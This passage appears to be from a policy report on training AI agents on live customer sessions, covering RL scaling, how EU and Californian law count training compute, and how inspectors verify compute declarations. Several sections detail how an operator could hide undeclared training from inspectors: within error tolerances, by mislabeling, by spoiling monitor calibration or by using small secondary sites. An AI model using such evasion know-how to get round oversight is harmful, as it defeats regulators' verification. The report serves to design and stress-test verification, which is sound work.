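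Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. Suppose an agent completes a certain kind of job once in 1,000 attempts. In simulation, the developer can give it 128 attempts at one such task, with a 12 percent chance of at least one success, and can continue if they all fail. Live sessions don't allow such repeats, but there are about 800,000 sessions a day in the worked example. If 1 percent involve this kind of job, the agent will succeed about eight times a day. A large volume of sessions can partly replace repeated attempts if the jobs are similar enough for one success to help with the next. However, almost 8,000 customers a day would receive failed work, and many would probably stop asking for this kind of job.

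Even with plenty of successes, improvement may be slow. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, written in November 2025, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compared giving OpenAI's reasoning models more reinforcement learning with giving the finished models more inference compute, which lets them generate more tokens before answering. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much training compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. Each tenfold increase in training compute therefore added about half as many percentage points, so Ord estimated that going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The training curve for o3, a later model, roughly fitted this estimate.

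Ord's estimate implies a gain of about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute. In the worked example, the gain from live updates therefore depends heavily on how much compute the developer had already used on reinforcement learning in simulation. If that equalled the compute for a year of live updates, the first year would double the total and add about 4.5 points (15 × log₁₀ 2), and the second would add 2.6. If it was ten times as much, the first year would add only 0.6 points, and if it was a tenth as much, about 16.

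These numbers come from a mathematics test and are based on the assumption that a model learns as much from live tokens as from simulated ones, so they are only a rough guide for agents. Still, they suggest that live training would most improve models that have had little reinforcement learning, which are the models customers are least likely to use.

Spending less compute on rollouts makes little difference here. If simulated rollouts take three times as much chip time as updates, a developer that gets its episodes from customers can train on four times as many tokens with the same chips. By Ord's estimate, four times as much training adds about 9 points, before subtracting any loss from noisier feedback.

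Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes how far Ord's estimate generalises. OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the original charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few data points. Algorithms have probably improved since then too. In another study of reinforcement learning, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at much smaller scales. If the slope were twice Ord's, the first year of live updates in the example above would add 9 points instead of 4.5.

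The reply also addresses whether reinforcement learning creates ability. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that extra inference is often more efficient for tasks a model can already solve. But it argues that reinforcement learning also makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not have done with any amount of inference, including many of the long tasks that the evaluation group METR uses to test agents. Both agree that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to use longer outputs well.

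That is a reason to take live sessions seriously as they grow longer. Google's Gemini Spark, introduced in May 2026, is a personal agent that works on long tasks in the background, even when the user's laptop is closed. These products give a developer real examples of the work that is hardest to simulate, such as jobs where the user changes her mind halfway through. The customer also pays for the long outputs that Ord expects to become a growing cost.

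Longer sessions also mean fewer sessions for the same amount of text. Five billion tokens contain about 167,000 sessions of 30,000 tokens but only 5,000 sessions of a million tokens. If the reward is simply success or failure, each session provides at most one bit of information, however long it is. Ord gives this as a reason for the poor returns from reinforcement learning, and estimates that it receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as ordinary text prediction. User corrections and test results during a session would help by providing more than one signal.

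A developer can also take tasks from live sessions and have its model practise them in simulation. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting that allows training on "full environments", and ChatGPT's general opt-out doesn't affect that setting. OpenAI doesn't explain how it uses these environments. With a copy of the repository, the request and the tests, a developer could let its model attempt a customer's job 128 times without bothering the customer. This would make live sessions much more useful for teaching the model new abilities, but the developer would have to generate the extra rollouts on its own chips.

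If a coding assistant can already complete a job when the user approves every step, turning it into an autonomous agent may not require much new ability. Live training may then only need to make it ask for approval less often. Teaching it to recover from mistakes that the user would have caught is harder, and would probably require simulation or many long sessions in which the agent worked alone.

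## How laws and guidelines count this compute

A developer may be able to leave customer sessions out of the total it reports to a regulator, depending on how the law defines training compute. In the European Union and California, that total helps determine which developers must assess and report the risks of their models. Neither set of rules bans training agents, but a tools-only rule could well borrow their definitions.

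The EU's AI Act puts extra obligations on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The provider, normally the company that develops the model and markets it under its own name, must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

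### The Commission's two definitions

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to calculate total training compute. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Paragraph 118 gives "training compute" two meanings. For a model without systemic risk, it means the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model has it, it means the cumulative compute used for training. In a live loop, the narrower definition covers the update, which takes about 6N FLOP per token. It probably excludes the 2N FLOP per token for generating the rollout, because that forward pass produces text without changing any weights.

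The broader definition determines whether a model has crossed 10²⁵ FLOP. It draws on recital 111 of the Act's explanatory preamble. The recital includes compute for activities that are "intended" to make the model more capable "prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The Commission considers a complete list of such activities impossible. Its general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

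Under a more specific rule, a provider should count the forward passes used to generate synthetic data that the public can't access, including those for samples it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10.

The Commission also lists compute that providers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
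- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them
- training the parent model in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models
- repeating calculations to save memory during an update

### Does a customer's session count?

None of these rules mentions a rollout that a model generates for a customer and the developer later trains on.

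Read literally, the rule on synthetic data covers the compute used to generate live rollouts, because a model wrote the tokens, the public can't see them, and the developer used them for training. The rule applies regardless of who paid for the forward passes or whether the output was also useful to somebody else. The general rule also supports counting this compute, since a rollout has to be generated before the developer can score it or train on it. Excluding it would also be inconsistent, because a developer could then cut its reported total from 8N to 6N per token just by moving from simulation to live training.

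The argument against counting rests mainly on the word "intended" in the recital. A developer runs a customer's request because the customer wants an answer, and would have used the same compute even if it had never trained on the session. The Commission's reason for counting discarded samples also assumes that the provider generated them for training. The guidelines don't define synthetic data, and many engineers would use the term only for data generated as training material.

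But a company that trains on live sessions serves its customers partly to train its model. Cursor has to serve each checkpoint to users before it can calculate the next update, so serving customers is a step in its training process. The argument from intention is even weaker if a developer gives its product away mainly to collect sessions. It is strongest if a company sells a coding assistant for a year and only then decides to train on the stored logs.

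The phrase "prior to deployment" could exclude the updates as well as the sessions, depending on what counts as deployment. A developer with a five-hour cycle deploys a new version almost five times a day. If deployment means the model's first release, none of the live training counts. If each version has its own deployment, nearly all of it comes before the latest version's deployment.

The guidelines suggest that the updates count. They say a provider that expects to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP should monitor its compute "throughout the model's entire lifecycle" and notify the Commission if the total later crosses the threshold. That instruction would make little sense if compute stopped counting at release. The recital also says that the total "includes" the activities it describes, so others may count too. In any case, a recital can't override the Act's articles, and Article 51 refers to the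 cumulative compute used for training, with no cut-off at deployment.

Outside experts Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) also recommended a broad count in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service. They proposed counting all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates in deployed models, with exclusions based on clear criteria. That would cover live updates, though the word "directly" again leaves it unclear whether the compute used to run the sessions counts. The study also warned that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one, and that some newer training methods rely heavily on inference-style computation.

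The updates therefore almost certainly count, but it is unclear whether the sessions do. Counting the sessions used for training seems closer to the Commission's general rule, though under the current text a provider could reasonably defend leaving them out.

The case for counting sessions that the developer doesn't train on is weaker. If the developer uses one token in ten and the other nine count as "discarded data", generation adds 20N for each token in the update instead of 2N. Counting discarded output makes sense when a developer generates eight answers to one prompt and keeps the best, but most customers' requests are unrelated. Counting them all would make the training total depend largely on how popular the product was. The Commission would have a better case against a developer that ran every session through a quality filter and kept only the top tenth.

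A coding product may offer several companies' models, and its owner may later train a model to predict the text of the stored sessions. The rule on synthetic data doesn't explicitly require that the provider's own model generated the data. To estimate the compute used to generate sessions with a competitor's model, the owner would need to know how many active parameters that model has, which the competitor may keep secret.

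### Scoring, testing and failed experiments

A developer can leave out the compute it uses to train a reward model, such as one that predicts which replies users will like, but this exclusion covers only training. The guidelines don't specify how to count the compute used when a finished reward model or a judge scores sessions. Those scores determine how the agent's weights change, so this compute should probably count under the general rule. The hindsight pass in self-distillation should count for the same reason.

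The exclusion is hard to apply when one model is both the agent and the judge, because it holds "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model". A developer might train an agent to judge its own work and argue that this part of the training is exempt. But that training also changes the agent's weights, and the Commission's general rule is that providers should include any compute that directly contributes to such changes. The general rule seems the better guide here, because otherwise a developer could exempt part of an agent's training by relabeling it as training a judge.

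Tests of a new checkpoint are evaluations, so the developer can leave them out of its compute count. It can also leave out failed experiments with rewards and settings if their only benefit was what its engineers learned. These experiments may use much more compute than all the disputed parts of user sessions, since development took over 90 percent of the compute for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning.

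The same exclusion covers some indirect uses of customer sessions. If engineers read complaints and write harder practice tasks in response, the compute used to run the sessions doesn't count, because the sessions improve the model only through what humans learnt from them. The compute used when the model later attempts those tasks in simulation does count.

### The 30 percent margin

Providers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. They should document their assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

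One of the two methods the Commission describes multiplies the number of chips by the time in use, their peak speed and their average utilisation. To use it, the provider has to decide which chips to include. Chips that serve customers belong in the calculation only if the user sessions count towards training compute. If the same chips alternate between serving and training, the provider also needs records of when they switched.

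The other method counts operations from the model's architecture. For some dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the Commission estimates 6N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters. A provider that applied this formula to all 1.04 trillion parameters of a model like Composer 2, instead of the 32 billion active ones, would overstate its compute more than thirtyfold.

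The margin allows for uncertainty about quantities such as utilisation. The guidelines do not explicitly allow providers to use it to leave out compute they know they should count, but an omission within the margin could be hard to distinguish from an honest estimate.

The table shows how a hypothetical model's total compute depends on what the provider counts after release. The model had used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by its first release and then entered the live loop from the worked example.

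| Compute counted after release | Added in a year (10²⁴ FLOP) | Total after a year (10²⁴ FLOP) | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.0 | Never |
| Updates | 1.7 | 9.7 | 14 months |
| Updates and the sessions used in them | 2.2 | 10.2 | 11 months |
| The same, plus one pass by a judge of the same size | 2.8 | 10.8 | 9 months |
| Updates and all sessions, if the developer trains on a tenth of the tokens | 7.3 | 15.3 | 3 months |

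A provider that counted only updates would report 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after a year and stay below the threshold. The margin around that figure runs from 6.8 to 12.6 × 10²⁴, which includes every other total in the table except the last. If two companies trained identical models the same way but counted compute differently, only one of them might have to notify the Commission.

A notification must state the compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider estimated it, so the Commission could see whether the estimate included user sessions. But a provider that interprets the rules in a way that keeps it below the threshold doesn't send a notification. The European Commission says its AI Office can still ask any provider of a general-purpose model for technical documentation, including the computational resources used.

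A steady loop also makes it easy to predict when a provider will cross the threshold. A provider that counts updates and plans to run the loop for two years can calculate on the first day that it will pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 14 months. On a strict reading, the two-week notification period begins when the provider knows this, which could be more than a year before it crosses. If the provider reviews the loop every month and may stop it at any time, it is less clear when it knows that it will cross the threshold.

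Over a single year, the choice of what to count matters only for models that start the loop between about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A model that passed the threshold before release already has the extra obligations. A model that started the loop at 10²⁴ FLOP would end the year at 8.3 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold, even if all the sessions counted.

### Later changes to a model

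The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run and to include everything the provider does to the model afterward. A year of live training may produce 1,752 versions, but they are all legally the same model. The provider must keep its documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, continue to assess and reduce that risk.

An earlier draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), would have treated a provider's modifications to its own model as a distinct model if they used more than a third of the relevant compute threshold. For the ordinary obligations of general-purpose models, that was about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The live loop would have passed this after four cycles, so the provider would have needed separate documentation for a new model every 20 hours. For systemic risk, the figure was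 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the loop would have taken nearly two years to reach. The final guidelines contain no such rule for the original provider.

The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models set a compute threshold for downstream modifiers, which are companies that modify another company's model. A modifier normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, but if the original model had systemic risk, it also takes on the obligations for such models.

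Suppose a company runs the live loop on somebody else's model, with 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit is 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the company does no other training, its updates reach this limit after 1,000 cycles, or about seven months. Because the original training took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the narrower definition applies, and the company can probably leave out the sessions. If the sessions did count, it would reach the limit in about five months.

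This calculation adds all the updates together, although the guidelines don't explicitly require this for modifiers. A single update uses 0.03 percent of the original compute, so if each one counted as a separate modification, the company could train on live sessions for decades without becoming a provider. That would defeat the purpose of the rule, so the Commission would presumably add the updates together.

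The one-third limit is also only an indicator. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Live training might teach a coding assistant to work for hours without approval while using far less than a third of the original compute, and the Commission could argue that this is a significant change. But the Commission's summary says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and it ties those circumstances to the one-third limit.

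### California and New York

California's SB 53 is clearer about later training. It applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" in that total. Live updates therefore count, and the text has no phrase such as "prior to deployment" that might exclude them.

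The statute doesn't mention synthetic data, discarded samples or reward models, and it sets no margin of error. It counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, which easily covers rollouts in a simulator and probably covers a judge's scoring. It might also cover training a reward model, which the Commission excludes. The word "for" raises the same question about customer sessions as "intended" does in Europe, because the developer generated the sessions for a customer before using them for training.

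Whether sessions count would rarely matter at California's higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In the worked example, a year of updates adds 1.7 percent of that threshold, and the sessions add another 0.6 percent. A model that started the year at 9.8 × 10²⁵ would finish just below the threshold if only updates counted and just above it if sessions did too. Counting sessions would matter for more models if the loops were much larger or the software trained on every turn as a separate sample.

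For models already above the threshold, it is harder to determine when a developer must report a change. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide what is substantial. Each five-hour update may change the model only slightly, but the changes may add up to a large one over six months. The statute doesn't specify which earlier version to compare against, so a developer that always compared each update with the previous version might never have to publish a new report.

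New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a developer can't assume that a compute total calculated for California will also be right for New York. When the act was still a bill, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* noted that the bill's standard for liability was narrower than California's because it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Differences in how the two laws define training could matter just as much for a live loop. California's law explicitly mentions later reinforcement learning, whereas a law that referred only to the compute used to train a model would leave room for the European argument about deployment.

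California's definitions may also change. By 1 January 2027, and each year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. It must consider whether someone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. Counting customer sessions would make verification harder, because an outsider would need to know which sessions the developer had trained on as well as how much compute it had used.

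## What compute totals can show an inspector

The laws in Europe and California rely on figures that developers calculate themselves. An inspector who doesn't trust a developer has to compare those figures with something harder to falsify, such as the number of chips at a site, the hours they ran and the electricity they drew.

### How compute accounting works

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's job into four checks: whether the operator's declarations are accurate, whether the declared work follows the rules, whether known data centres are doing undeclared work, and whether there are hidden data centres. A developer that secretly trains on customer sessions can pass the accuracy check with honest records of its customer service, but the check for undeclared work could catch it.

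To test a declaration, the inspector reruns randomly chosen pieces of work from the operator's registry. For customer service, this means giving the same model the same request and checking whether the answer is roughly the same. For training, it means repeating a short stretch of the run and comparing the resulting weights. The reruns have to happen on chips that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart say is hard to achieve.

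The inspector also needs an independent estimate of all the computation the chips did. No sensor measures this directly, because a chip may run at under 1 percent to about 90 percent of its peak speed, depending on the work. Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate it.

An inspector can compare the hours the chips were active with the hours the declared work should have taken. Suppose an operator declares 10²⁴ FLOP of work on H100s, and a competent operator would reach 40 percent of peak speed. The work should take about 700,000 chip-hours. If the chips were active for 900,000, about 200,000 are unexplained.

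An inspector can estimate the number of operations from the power the chips draw and compare it with the declared number. This is harder for training than for inference, because training software often repeats calculations to save memory. The inspector can also compare the pattern of power draw over time with the pattern the declared work should produce, and accept only the hours that match.

These methods are meant for large projects. Baker and colleagues consider work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they warn that small deployments could go undetected within the sensors' margins of error. If that means at least 2,000 chips for three months, the smallest project in their scope uses about 4.3 million chip-hours. The live updates in the worked example would take more than three years to use that many. Scher and Thiergart focus on large pre-training runs, and O'Gara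 and colleagues aim their hardware mechanisms at frontier developers, who may train on more than 100,000 H100s.

### The live loop in the ledger

The inspector's ledger for a site has one line:

total use = declared training + declared inference + remainder

The operator of the 10,000-chip site in the earlier example declared 5.5 million chip-hours a month for customers and 1.2 million for permitted training. The inspector accepted a remainder of up to 0.2 million.

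Suppose the chips are H100s and the operator secretly runs the live loop from the worked example. The 5.5 million chip-hours for customers already include the sessions. If the inspector re-runs some of them, the answers will match, because the model did write them for customers. The undeclared updates occupy 135 chips, or about 97,000 chip-hours a month, which is half of what the inspector accepts as error. Adding a hindsight pass and a pass by a judge of the same size brings the total to 162,000 chip-hours, which is still within the accepted error.

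The same training in simulation would need about 400 more chips to generate the rollouts. That would bring the total to 385,000 chip-hours, almost twice the tolerance, so the training would be detectable. Using customers' sessions instead makes it undetectable at this site.

The operator is easier to detect while it is developing the loop. If it needs as much experimentation as Olmo 3 did, its total compute will be at least 11 times what goes into the updates customers receive, or over a million chip-hours a month at the same pace. Software that treats every turn of a session as a separate sample would use 1.5 million. An inspector could notice either, unless the operator had declared the work as something else.

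The operator could eliminate the remainder by falsely listing the updates as permitted training, for example as work on a narrow model. Inspectors can usually catch this by re-running a random sample of the declared training. If the updates make up 8 percent of it, a sample of 20 pieces will miss them about 19 percent of the time, and a sample of 50 will miss them less than 2 percent of the time.

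It may be safer for an operator to hide the updates among the hours it reports for serving customers. Suppose the inspector assumes that the chips reach 10 percent of their peak speed when serving customers. If they actually reach 10.2 percent, the declared work takes about 108,000 fewer chip-hours than the inspector expects, which is enough for a month of updates. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high efficiency so that operators can't gain hours this way. But an honest operator might run its chips less efficiently to give customers quick answers, and would then have hours it couldn't explain.

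### How small the tolerance would have to be

An inspector can learn almost nothing by comparing the loop's compute with a legal threshold. A year of updates takes 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 17 percent of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The European Commission allows a 30 percent margin of error, which at the threshold equals the compute for 21 months of updates.

An inspector who measures a whole site's compute needs a tolerance smaller than the loop's share of the site's chip-hours to detect the loop. The table gives that share for sites of different sizes.

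| H100 chips at the site | Updates only (135 chips) | Updates, a judge and a hindsight pass (225 chips) | Same training in simulation (about 535 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.5% | 22.5% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 1.35% | 2.25% | 5.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.14% | 0.23% | 0.54% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.014% | 0.023% | 0.054% |

Totals alone could reveal the updates only if the tolerance were below about 1.3 percent at a site with 10,000 chips and below 0.14 percent at one with 100,000. Ordinary variation is about as large as the first figure. Baker and colleagues note that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day.

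A developer with more customers might also train on more sessions, so the loop could grow with the site. If generating text takes three times as much chip time as training on it, a developer that trains on every token it serves uses a third as many chip-hours for training as for serving. A tolerance of 1 percent of the serving time therefore allows it to train on about 3 percent of the tokens. In the example above, the accepted remainder of 0.2 million chip-hours would cover training on 11 percent of everything the site served.

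The operator may not need to run the loop all month, either. By the worked example's arithmetic, updates on as many tokens as Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used would take about 2,500 chip-hours, or 0.035 percent of the month's total at the 10,000-chip site. No method that Baker and colleagues describe is nearly that precise.

### How much work a power meter can miss

A meter on the power cable has the advantage that the operator doesn't control it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation such a meter would fail to rule out.

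The energy used by an operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, an older training chip, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. An inspector who knows only how many operations the operator declared has to accept any energy total that averages out within that range. If the declared operations use the least energy, the operator can use up to 1.09 picojoules per declared operation for other work. The hidden operations that used the least energy, in an 8-bit format, took about 0.51 picojoules each, so the operator can hide about two of them for each declared operation, as long as the chip has time to run them.

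Kimpson and colleagues measure hidden work relative to what the chip could do running declared work at full speed. In the worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times that capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run faster than 16-bit ones. A real operator may be unable to reach this upper bound, but in an experiment the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 times that capacity while using the same energy as an honest run.

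The bound falls to 0.34 if the inspector re-runs the declared work to measure its energy cost and also knows the chip's clock speed. No deployable method can verify the clock speed yet, and the bound stays near 1 if the inspector doesn't know it. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power, the bound falls to 0.059.

The live updates need as many operations as 54 H100s could perform at peak speed. Even with the bound at 0.059, they would be detectable only at a site with fewer than about 900 chips. This assumes that the A100 results apply to H100s and to whole sites, which Kimpson and colleagues haven't tested. An inspector may do somewhat better than the bound suggests, because the experiment hid work behind calculations made artificially easy by the choice of numbers, and a developer that serves real customers can't choose its numbers so freely.

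### Sites that declare only inference

The size of the loop matters much less if the site isn't supposed to do any training. If a developer declares that one of its data centres only serves customers, a single training update there is a violation, and the inspector only has to recognise it.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a way to detect undeclared training from the current a chip draws. Kimpson clamped a probe around the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip was idle, reading prompts or generating text. Software learned the current patterns of these permitted activities, without any examples of training, and raised an alarm when the current differed from them. Kimpson then hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among ordinary inference. The software detected all of them, with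 a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The result comes from one chip running a model with 168 million parameters, and the chip was idle for almost all of the 8.8 hours. A busy product with several models and constantly changing traffic would probably cause more false alarms. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The software reacted just as strongly to a training run that discarded all its updates. An alarm is still enough to justify an investigation, much as an anomaly is under nuclear safeguards.

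The recordings of permitted work are a serious weakness. Kimpson used 340 five-second recordings to set how unusual the current had to be to trigger an alarm. When he added 18 recordings of training to them, the software stopped detecting the hidden run that most resembled inference, and there were no false alarms to reveal the problem. A developer already running a live loop when the inspector arrived could spoil the recordings in this way unintentionally. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and later test the monitor with known training. The test has to resemble the training an operator might hide, because the spoiled monitor still recognised ordinary training.

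Scoring is harder to catch than the updates. If the site's declaration covers inference in general, it also permits judging and hindsight passes.

The developer can also do the updates at a second site, which would receive the recorded sessions from the serving site and send back new weights a few hours later. The second site needs only 135 chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and from outside its power use looks like that of other large electricity customers. At the same rate, 135 chips draw about 0.14 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could exempt data centres with few AI chips, though they warn that training spread over many sites may make even relatively small ones worth monitoring. Live training is another reason to be careful with such exemptions, because a single small site can do the updates.

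### Updates without rollouts

Some sites may have permission to do reinforcement learning, for example on narrow systems. At those sites, the inspector can check whether the declared rollouts are enough to account for the declared updates.

Suppose a developer declares 97,000 chip-hours of reinforcement-learning updates in a month. Based on Gao and colleagues' measurements, an inspector would expect roughly 290,000 chip-hours of rollouts if the developer generated the episodes in simulation. If the registry lists only 10,000 chip-hours of rollouts, most of the episodes must have come from somewhere else, and customer sessions are the obvious candidate.

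An inspector can infer much only from a large gap between expected and recorded rollout compute. Going by Gholipour and colleagues' lower figure for rollouts, the inspector might expect 97,000 chip-hours instead of 290,000. Developers can also train on the same episode several times. With four passes over each episode, generation falls from a third of the update's FLOP to a twelfth. Rollouts may also be missing for innocent reasons, such as the developer having bought the episodes or generated them at another site or in an earlier month.

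A developer can also avoid the test by declaring the updates as supervised training, which needs no rollouts. Both kinds of training take about 6N FLOP per token, so the compute totals look the same. Re-running the update as declared should expose a false label, because reinforcement learning scales each episode's contribution by its reward and would produce different model weights.

However, the label may be true. If REINFORCE gives successes a reward of 1 and failures 0, with no baseline, it makes the same update as supervised training on the successful sessions, because the failures contribute nothing. A developer that scores its customers' sessions, discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the rest can honestly say that it did supervised training. To object, an inspector would need to know how the developer chose the sessions and have a rule that forbids training an autonomous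 agent, whatever the method.

### Recognising training by its power draw

An inspector at a site that does both inference and permitted training would like to know which chips are training at any moment. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current of an H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Their software could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy from five seconds of data.

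The clearest sign of training was the optimizer step, when the chip writes the new weights to memory. Memory speed limits this step, so power briefly drops. Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways to disguise training as inference. Software given examples of three disguises detected the fourth at least 99 percent of the time, with one exception. When the operator trained only a low-rank adapter and ran inference between updates, detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent. Adding a check for the power drop raised it to at least 98 percent.

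A live loop could closely resemble that exception. A developer might train adapters on its serving chips and fill the time between updates with customers' requests. In the experiment, the disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent, partly because some of them spent chip time on decoy inference. A developer with real customers could spend that time on paid requests instead of decoys.

Readings from the chips' built-in sensors can also reveal training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second on nine types of chip. Their accuracy in identifying training was 98.2 percent, but only 43 to 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads. The method also needs hardware that stops the operator from faking the readings.

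Even 98 percent accuracy leaves many false alarms when few chips are training. Rahman and Tajdari's software wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the runs that weren't training. If 135 chips at a 10,000-chip site are training and the rest are serving customers, the software would flag about 134 of the training chips and 302 of the others. Watching for longer would help if the errors were random, but some kinds of inference may trigger a false alarm every time.

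Reading prompts resembles training because both are limited by how fast the chip can calculate, while generating text is not. Kimpson used his own recordings to test two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One flagged all of the prompt reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4 percent of it but completely missed a hidden training run. Coding agents read long files and histories, so their normal work includes a lot of prompt reading, the activity that is easiest to mistake for training.

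Live updates could also be harder to detect if each five-hour cycle ends in a single large update, because the optimizer steps would be hours apart. Every training recording that Gargiulo and Kulp made contained at least one complete update, and Kimpson counted a five-second window as training only if it contained a complete optimizer step. Their results don't show how well a probe would recognise hours of forward and backward passes without an optimizer step. The backward passes should still look different from generating text, but it is unclear whether they look different from processing prompts.

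A single meter for a whole data centre would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. During a large training run, power rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange results, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this pattern in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In simulated data, their method found at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases.

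In those simulations, the main training run had 90 percent of the site's peak computing power. The method also found every run when this share was as low as 20 percent, but the live updates would occupy only 1.35 percent of the chips at the 10,000-chip site. Kimpson and colleagues also included four small training runs in the simulated sites, each with 1.25 percent of the power, and treated them as normal background. A detector calibrated this way would probably ignore a live loop of about the same size.

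### Network traffic

Training chips constantly exchange gradients, the values used to update each weight. This traffic would be a useful sign of training, but *How to Catch a GPU* points out that it stays on a data centre's internal network. From outside, an observer might notice downloads of data or uploads of checkpoints, but an operator can mix these with ordinary traffic. A live loop also needs to move little data in or out of the data centre. Five billion tokens of text take up roughly 20 gigabytes, and compressed weight changes like Composer 2's add only a few gigabytes more.

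Taps inside the data centre could reveal much more. Baker and colleagues propose taps that record a random sample of the data passing between servers, so that an inspector can compare it with the declared work. With eight chips in each server, the live updates would need about 17 of the 1,250 servers at the 10,000-chip site. An inspector who tapped a random tenth of the servers would have about a one-in-six chance of missing all 17. Moving the taps every month would soon make detection likely.

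This assumes that the inspector can recognise an update from one server's traffic, which would be harder if the developer trained adapters and so exchanged far fewer gradients. Engineers would also have to develop taps that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues list analysing the recorded traffic as an unsolved problem.

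## What checks on weights, data and records can show

Training on live sessions may use too little compute to stand out in a site's total, but it still changes the model's weights. It also sends customers' sessions to the training chips and new weights back to the serving chips, and it needs code that turns sessions into rewards. An inspector can look for any of these directly.

### Checking answers against committed weights

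A developer can commit to a set of weights by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from the file that stores them. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but changing a single bit of the file would produce a different hash. After even one live update, the model's weights would no longer match the published hash.

However, the hash only identifies a file, and the developer could keep that file on disk while its chips serve another version. The inspector therefore has to check that customers' answers come from the committed weights, usually by recomputing a random sample of them. Even answers that do come from those weights rarely match the recomputed ones exactly, because a chip's rounding errors depend on its type and on the other requests it is processing. A useful check has to distinguish this noise from a changed model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites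 an experiment in which one model answered the same request 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness turned off, and produced 80 different answers.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a text came from the committed model by comparing fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. Once every 32 tokens, the serving software records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer and compresses them to 258 bytes. The inspector then runs the same text through the committed model and compares the values. In tests on three open-weight models, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. However, Karvonen and colleagues write that its single threshold fails to detect minor deviations such as quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits).

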